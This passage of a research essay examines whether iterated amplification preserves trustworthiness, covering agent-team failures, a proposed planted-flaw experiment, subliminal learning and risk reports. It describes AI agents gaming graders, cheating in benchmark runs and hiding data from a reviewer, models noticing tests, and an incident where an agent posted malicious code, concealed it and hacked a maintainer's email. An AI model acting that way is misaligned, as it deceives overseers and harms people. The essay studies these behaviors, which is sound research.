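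| Redundancy against error | Absent | Mostly absent | Altered: a grader picks from many solutions | Optional: a vote on finished answers | Varies from none to a vote on every step |
| Corrigible decompositions | Not at risk: fixed splits | Mostly not at risk: splits written by people | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Training each node only on its own answer | Present | Not applicable: no training | Present with human labels, often lost without them | Absent | Absent where teams are trained |
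| Overseer able to inspect the model | Altered: readable summaries | Altered: readable traces | Altered: readable steps | Altered: partly readable reasoning | Altered: readable messages |
| No external reward | Present | Altered: answer keys guided developers | Altered: answer keys guided graders | Absent | Absent where teams are trained |

### Entries open to dispute

In the original method, as OpenAI described it, people show the system how to split a task instead of supplying labels or a reward function. For the book summarizer and the step-graded models, people supplied the labels and did none of the splitting. This is a large change, because whoever splits a question also decides what matters to the answer. The table still lists it as "altered" because people's judgments determined what the models learned.

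The language-model systems may have kept less of the restriction on inputs than it appears. The book summarizer read about 600 tokens at a time, and *SwarmBench* (2026) describes agent teams in which the lead agent gives each subagent its own context, role, model and set of tools. But Christiano considered 10⁸ possible inputs fairly safe, a limit that allows only about ten words of ordinary English. At the same rate, there are roughly 10³⁵⁰ possible 600-token passages.

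Small contexts are still useful because they weaken the effect of a user's wrong suggestion, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues found. Separating contexts limits how many of them contain a misleading remark, but the remark can still do harm in those that do.

Whether a decomposition is corrigible hardly matters when a program cuts a book into passages, because this can't start a search for the best way to satisfy a guess about what people want. But a lead agent could easily ask one subagent what the user wants and another how best to achieve it, which is the split Christiano warned about. Anthropic's published rules for its lead agent cover clear goals, output formats and the number of subagents, but not this danger.

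The source of the grades determines whether step grading trains each step only on its own merits. Human labels usually judge the step itself. The common substitute is to score a step by how often solutions continued from it succeed, which can reward the step for its later effects. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a step scores 0.6 because three of five attempts continued from it reach the right answer.

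Developers also train agent teams on results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose lead agent learned to start up to 100 subagents. Its reward was

r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

where the first term measures the team's performance on the task. The other two are bonuses for running subagents in parallel and for getting subtasks finished, and their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink as training goes on. The lead agent therefore learns whatever ways of splitting work raise the score, whether or not a person would approve of them.

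The entries for inspection overstate how much of that feature the systems kept. A person can read a chain of thought, a tree of summaries or Ought's traces and see what one step passed to the next. Christiano wanted an overseer who could also find out why the model produced each output, and none of these systems provides that.

### Why developers gave features up

Human labels are expensive. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers automatically, but they found no simple way to grade steps automatically. The step grader in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) was trained without human labels and was competitive with graders trained on experts' labels, so developers have little financial reason to keep people involved.

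Grading only the outcome saves people effort mainly on tasks with an answer key. Without one, as Lightman and colleagues point out, a person can decide whether a solution is right only by looking for its first mistake. This takes the same work as grading the steps up to that mistake, so grading only the outcome would save little or no effort on the transit question.

Performance was another reason, as Reppert and colleagues had predicted. DeepSeek's decision to leave human examples out of R1-Zero illustrates this. But developers sometimes accept a small loss in performance, as DeepSeek did to make the released model's reasoning easier to read.

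Where a program can check the answer, an external reward may also be safer to train on than a learned judge. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the hardest to exploit, because they rest on known correct answers. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained against a step grader learned in one case to put its whole solution into a single step, which defeated the purpose of grading steps. In another case, it gave replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Adding rewards for correct final answers helped, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the step grades, training still collapsed at training step 365.

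Christiano left out external rewards because a model can exploit a flawed measure. In school mathematics, the same reasoning favors the answer key over the learned grader, because the key usually has fewer flaws. It does not favor external rewards on tasks like transit design, where the available measures are poor.

### How agent teams fail

Agent teams have lost most of the features, and researchers have studied their failures in detail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

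- Poor system design, such as unclear tasks or roles, made up 44.2% of the failures.
- Breakdowns between agents, such as miscommunication or conflicting objectives, made up 32.3%.
- Missing or inadequate checks of the work made up 23.5%.

Many systems had an agent to check results, but its checks were often shallow. Confirming that a program compiles, for example, doesn't show that it does what the user asked. In two tests, redesigning the system improved success by 9.4% and 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison of agent teams to human organizations, which can fail badly even when their members are highly capable.

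Yudkowsky and Wentworth had made similar points about groups of well-meaning people. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also finds that a group can fail in ways its members don't. But it attributes many of the failures it covers to agents "failing incompetently", meaning that they are unreliable rather than pursuing goals of their own. Such failures are only indirect evidence about whether a group stays trustworthy.

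The percentages are also rough. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that several causes often interact in a single failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a developer can't use the list of 14 to predict which failures a particular design will have. A catalogue of failures also has no control group, so it can't show how many failures human judgment at each node would have prevented.

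Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents matched computing budgets. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In "centralized" teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. Independent teams therefore had the isolation of factored cognition but no agent acting as overseer.

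Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralized ones, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between teams, the growth of errors no longer significantly predicted performance. Central checking probably helps, but much less than the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

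The kind of task mattered more. Centralized teams did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, where different agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on Minecraft, the teams did 50.3% worse. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

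### When one agent's error reaches the others

Extra copies of a worker protect against random failures but not against attacks, because an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt them all. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano adds that passing ideas between members of a group might favor the ones that spread best, and that these could be harmful.

Ordinary mistakes can spread through agent teams too. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 planning a route on a street map, only one of which could see the walls. That agent swapped rows and columns, so it listed walls where its own map had none. The other agent corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list of walls, and the false walls shaped the route they agreed on. No outside source had misled either agent, and neither was trying to make the plan fail. Keeping information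 separate made the mistake harder to catch, because the second agent had no map of the walls to compare with the list.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied this kind of spread in six widely used systems for building agent teams. They found that a single false claim could become the view of the whole team as agents reused one another's messages. Their model resembles those for infectious diseases. Suppose each agent reads the messages of k others. Let β be the chance that an agent picks up the error from one of them in a given round, and δ the chance that an agent who has accepted the error drops it. Early on, the error spreads if

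βk > δ

In the fitted models, δ was never above 0.025, so agents that had accepted a false claim rarely gave it up. This is evidence against designs that rely on agents to correct one another without a separate check. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results show how errors spread but not how often they arise.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that errors spread easily because agents treat one another's messages as established facts, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and shared memory stores unverified claims. Every agent may see a bad answer on a shared message board, whereas in the basic form of HCH it goes only to the person who asked for it, who can reject it.

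A team's structure also affects how much damage a faulty member does. In experiments with deliberately faulty agents, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that performance dropped by 5.5% in a hierarchy, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge one another's messages, and adding an inspector to review them, corrected up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. These results support Christiano's emphasis on redundancy but are less relevant to his worry about attacks, since an input that corrupts every copy could corrupt the inspector too.

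### Features that nobody knew how to build

Nobody had worked out how to build restricted inputs, corrigible decompositions or inspection, so it may be unfair to say that later developers dropped them. Christiano had no satisfactory definition of complexity for restricted inputs and no full account of which ways of splitting a task are dangerous, and inspection needed tools that didn't exist. He also thought restricted inputs might be unnecessary if training could make the final model behave well in the worst case.

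This defense doesn't cover the features the book summarizer already had, such as human judgments at many nodes and the absence of an external reward. Later developers who dropped these features did so mainly because the alternatives were cheaper or worked better on tasks with checkable answers.

Some features have returned in other forms, most clearly redundancy. "The Six Sigma Agent" has several agents attempt each small step and looks for a consensus. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a team of research agents, the software withholds the lead agent's tool for sending its report until other agents have reviewed the work. The reviewers are agents that have finished a task, and they keep the history of their earlier work, so they don't start the review entirely fresh. Xie and colleagues added a software layer that traces the sources of claims in a team's messages, and it stopped errors from taking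 over in at least 89% of runs.

Human judgment has returned less directly, through written principles. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a safety grader trained on 106,000 prompts, with responses labeled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, has a model judge answers against a list of principles. Both resemble the version of HCH in which Alice's team writes a manual for Bob to follow. But Alice's manual explains how to split questions without setting off a dangerous search, while these principles mostly describe a good response. Training also tends to reduce the principles to a single score, so a model may be able to offset breaking one principle by doing well on the others.

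## Whether the success of decomposition tests the preservation claim

Christiano's proposal for iterated amplification, which splits hard tasks among copies of a model, claims that people or models can split up hard thinking and that a system trained this way stays trustworthy as it becomes more capable. Language models now summarize books in pieces, divide research among subagents and complete a puzzle of a million moves without an error. Each success is good evidence that its own kind of task can be split, but very weak evidence that a system trained by amplification would stay trustworthy.

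### What a working pipeline is evidence for

An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(success if the claim is true) / P(success if the claim is false)

A pipeline that splits a task would rarely succeed if the task couldn't be split, so success is strong evidence that it can be. The million-move puzzle, by contrast, would have come out the same whether or not models stay trustworthy through repeated training, because nobody trained a model on the result. Even if a pipeline had a 90% chance of working when the preservation claim is true and an 80% chance when it is false, success should move someone who started at 50% only to about 53%. Success is still slight evidence for the claim, because an overseer that often misled the group would also lower the group's scores. But a flaw that shows up rarely,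 or only where nobody can check the answer, would barely affect them.

Christiano's argument assumes an overseer who is trustworthy on small questions. Decomposition pipelines show that a language model is often competent at them, but this doesn't establish that it is trustworthy, because a worker who would sabotage the next question given a good opportunity can have the same record of 10,000 correct answers as an honest worker.

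At least one result is relevant to whether a group is as trustworthy as its members. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a model was less likely to give in to a user's wrong suggestion when it answered sub-questions in separate contexts. This result concerns honesty as well as accuracy, but they didn't retrain the model on the answers. Most studies of agent teams count failed tasks, which doesn't distinguish an untrustworthy team from an incompetent one.

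The remaining premises are that training on the group's answers loses nothing essential and that errors don't build up over rounds. Only a system that learns from its own combined answers can test these premises, and most pipelines and agent teams never learn this way. STaR learned from its own reasoning over several rounds, but that reasoning was filtered using an answer key. The 2018 amplification experiments used no answer key in training, but their overseer was an algorithm that never made a mistake, so they couldn't test whether an overseer's flaws are preserved or lost.

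### An overseer with a known flaw

An experiment that could refute the preservation claim would start with an overseer that researchers had deliberately given known flaws. In the transit case, they could train a model to judge designs sensibly except in 1% of its answers, where it unfairly favors one contractor's designs. They would then use this overseer to train a second model by iterated amplification for several rounds, since a single round can't show whether errors build up.

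The training could not use an answer key or any other measure of results. An answer key would tend to remove the bias whenever the favored design was worse, and the experiment would then show only that answer keys remove biases. A flawed measure of results could also teach the model new ways to cheat, which would skew the experiment's findings in the other direction.

After each round, the researchers would separately measure how well the model answers ordinary questions about transit and how often it prefers the contractor when two designs differ only in the contractor's name. A single combined score could rise because the model had become more knowledgeable, even while its bias was getting worse.

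Two comparison runs would help interpret the results. One would use an unbiased overseer, to show which flaws the training produces by itself. The other would train the model repeatedly on the overseer's unaided answers, to show how much decomposition helps or hurts.

Trustworthiness is hard to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. In one of his Toronto lectures, which Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that models can notice that they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

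A planted flaw avoids part of this problem because the researchers know exactly what to look for. But a planted bias may spread through training differently from one that arises naturally, and a bias toward one contractor is much simpler than a disposition to deceive people.

### How a flaw rate changes over rounds

If each round multiplies the flaw rate by a factor r, the rate after n rounds is

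fₙ = f₀ × rⁿ

as long as the rate stays low. The experiment's purpose is to estimate r. Starting from a flaw in 1% of answers, five rounds that each halve the rate bring it down to about 0.03%. Five rounds that each multiply it by 1.5 bring it up to about 7.6%. In a sample of 1,000 answers, that is the difference between probably finding no flawed answers and finding about 76. Even after one round, the researchers would expect about 5 in one case and 15 in the other.

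Slower growth is much harder to detect. If r is 1.05, the rate after five rounds is 1.28%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from 1% at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 23,000 answers from each of the two models. After fifty rounds the rate would be 11.5%, so a growth factor that is hard to detect in a short experiment could still make a long process unreliable.

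The value of r can also change between rounds. Suppose that three rounds each halve the flaw rate, bringing it to 0.125%, and the model then becomes capable enough to disguise the flaw from its overseer. If the rate triples in each of the next five rounds, it reaches about 30%. Researchers who stopped after the third round would have reported a clear success. The experiment should therefore continue past the point where the model becomes more capable than its original overseer, although that is also where measurement becomes hardest.

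### Training data that carries a hidden trait

The published experiments nearest to this test each meet some of its conditions. One group concerns distillation, and asks whether a model can pick up a trait from another model's output when the trait appears nowhere in it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can, and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment, which works as follows:

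1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love some animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favorite animal, 100 times each.

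Some student models develop the teacher model's preference, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" This would be worrying for amplification, in which a model trains on answers that copies of itself helped to write. No single example contains anything wrong, so an overseer could check every number in the training data without finding a problem.

But the effect was fragile. Both teams trained their openly available models with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and learning a small correction to them. A setting called the rank controls how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at intermediate ranks, and that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended heavily on the standard opening instruction that states the model's name and role. With the Qwen model, the untrained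 student named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training at the best rank, this rose to 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but only to 12.9% when the test had no opening instruction.

This makes subliminal learning a less likely route for flaws to spread through amplification, though it doesn't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. A love of wolves is an odd proxy for a disposition to deceive, and the experiment covers only one round. The experiment does show that inspecting training data for bad content is not enough to establish that the data is safe to learn from. A trait that depends on the opening instruction is also easy to miss, because a test with a different instruction may not reveal it.

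### Helping people to judge

Another group of experiments tests whether a model's help makes people better overseers. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) describes a model that learned to split programs into parts so that people could repair them. Earlier systems used fixed rules, such as cutting after a set number of lines, or examples that the researchers wrote. Here the goal was what the researchers called assistive value, which they measured by having people repair the programs and seeing whether they succeeded and how fast.

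In Wen and Zhong's study of RLHF from the same year, a model trained to win approval wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to run. A model trained for assistive value gains nothing from hiding a fault, because its score depends on people finding and fixing it. So the effect of training on an overseer depends heavily on what the overseer is asked to do. But assistive value measures results, and it works in competitive programming because tests can establish whether the repaired program is correct. No such tests could score a repaired transit plan.

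In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2 instead of on correct answers. The weaker model made many mistakes, but GPT-4 still did much better than it on language tasks. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training reinforced its own confident answers.

This meets two conditions of the test, a flawed overseer and no outcome reward, and it is encouraging where the overseer's errors are factual. However, the researchers measured accuracy, and a student's tendency to override its overseer could raise accuracy while weakening the overseer's control. Overriding is useful when the overseer has mislabeled a sentence, but less welcome when the overseer is deciding how much disruption a city should accept for a new rail line, because there the student is supposed to learn the overseer's judgment.

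### Models as judges and researchers

In later rounds of amplification, models do more of the judging, so it matters how well they judge work that has no answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about, with a score difference of at least two points.

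Even after this selection, they estimate that another human researcher would agree with the labels only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both among the best models at general agent tasks. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

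With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so it is risky to rank the models or draw much from the rerun. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It got 69% of them right, which implies that it chose correctly on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues think that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, and that future models could close the gap.

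TASTE measures competence, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is untrustworthy. But its results show that success on checkable tasks is a poor predictor of judgment on uncheckable ones. If we can't infer competence on uncheckable tasks from success on checkable ones, we have little reason to trust the larger inference from competence to trustworthiness.

Models do far better at alignment research when a benchmark can grade the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to fix a fault in a small model, such as deception or caving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and shared their scores. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

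share = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A team's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark got zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had proposed ideas for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because each person submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

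In one early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the trained model came close to the released model's scores on the same ten faults. This experiment is the closest of these to the goal of amplification, because one model improved the alignment of another that was headed for release. It also measured trustworthiness separately from capability, as a decisive test should.

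But benchmark scores guided every step, and the researchers chose the ten faults partly to avoid relying on human judgment. The trained model also didn't train a successor. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, or by using benchmark data and hiding it from the automated reviewer. The reviewer that approved code before each run was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some of the same problems the agents did.

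In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls problems with an easily checked numerical result "number-go-up tasks" and suggests giving them to AI, even AI that people don't fully trust. frmsaul includes predicting whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models among the problems that are hard to turn into such tasks. The preservation claim is a prediction of this kind.

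### How much a clean record counts

Someone could reply that a controlled experiment isn't the only kind of evidence. For years, developers have used their current models to write training data, grade answers and produce code for the next ones. This loosely resembles amplification, and it has not led to an obvious collapse in how models behave. If flaws grew by half in every generation, people would probably have noticed.

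Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this type. It claims that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have a severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about. A separate claim draws on training processes that the company designed to be adversarial, which is closer to an experiment with planted flaws. Anthropic draws a weaker conclusion from these, that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models' tendencies change suddenly with scale and that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

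A clean record is worth something, but simple arithmetic limits how much. Suppose each generation of models has a probability p of serious drift, independently of the others. The chance of ten clean generations in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁰

which is still 5% when p is 26%. Ten good generations therefore rule out a very high risk per generation, but not one that most people would consider unacceptable. People also stepped in between generations to fix what they found, so the record shows how well models and developers do together. It doesn't show what a loop would do if the overseer could no longer recognize the faults.

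The evaluation group METR questioned how much of the good record is due to alignment. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it, but did neither.

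If METR is right, the record gives amplification very little support. Each round is supposed to make the model more capable, so safety that depends on the model's limited capability decreases as the method succeeds.

Recent incidents also weaken the claim that years of use have passed without serious trouble. In September 2026, Cotra wrote of a wave of misalignment incidents, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Field describes an incident that Christiano recounted in Toronto, from an evaluation of Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When a maintainer stood in the way, it hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change. Nobody trained this agent by iterated amplification,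 so the incident doesn't refute Christiano's argument.

### Christiano's later views

Christiano's estimates of the danger have become very high. In the first Toronto lecture, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he opened by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to Field, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF, which Christiano helped invent, as a temporary fix. RLHF rewards a model for a high score, which it can get without trying to help anybody. As models improve, they learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

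Iterated amplification was meant to ease this problem by giving the human grader enough help to recognize a bad answer. But the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, focused on other work. Its first major report, in 2021, was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer.

The report explains why ordinary training might not achieve this. Suppose people train a model on questions they can answer themselves. The model may learn either to report what it knows or to predict what a person would conclude from the same evidence. Both approaches would score perfectly in training, and their answers differ only when people are mistaken. A model that predicts people's conclusions would look reliable in every test people could grade, but would confirm their mistakes on the questions where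 they most needed help.

The center has since worked on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, partly to estimate how likely a network is to misbehave in situations too rare to appear in testing. In 2018, Christiano told Yudkowsky that amplification still needed tools for inspecting models, and the center's research is largely an attempt to build them.

Patel summarizes the current plan for aligning a superintelligence as Christiano described it in November 2026. The hope is that once better graders are no longer enough, AI systems will work out the solution themselves while their abilities are growing very quickly. Like amplification, this plan uses today's models to align tomorrow's, but it lacks the step-by-step argument that trustworthiness would be preserved. Models would also have to judge alignment research for which no benchmark exists, and most of them do little better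 than guess on the small sample in TASTE.
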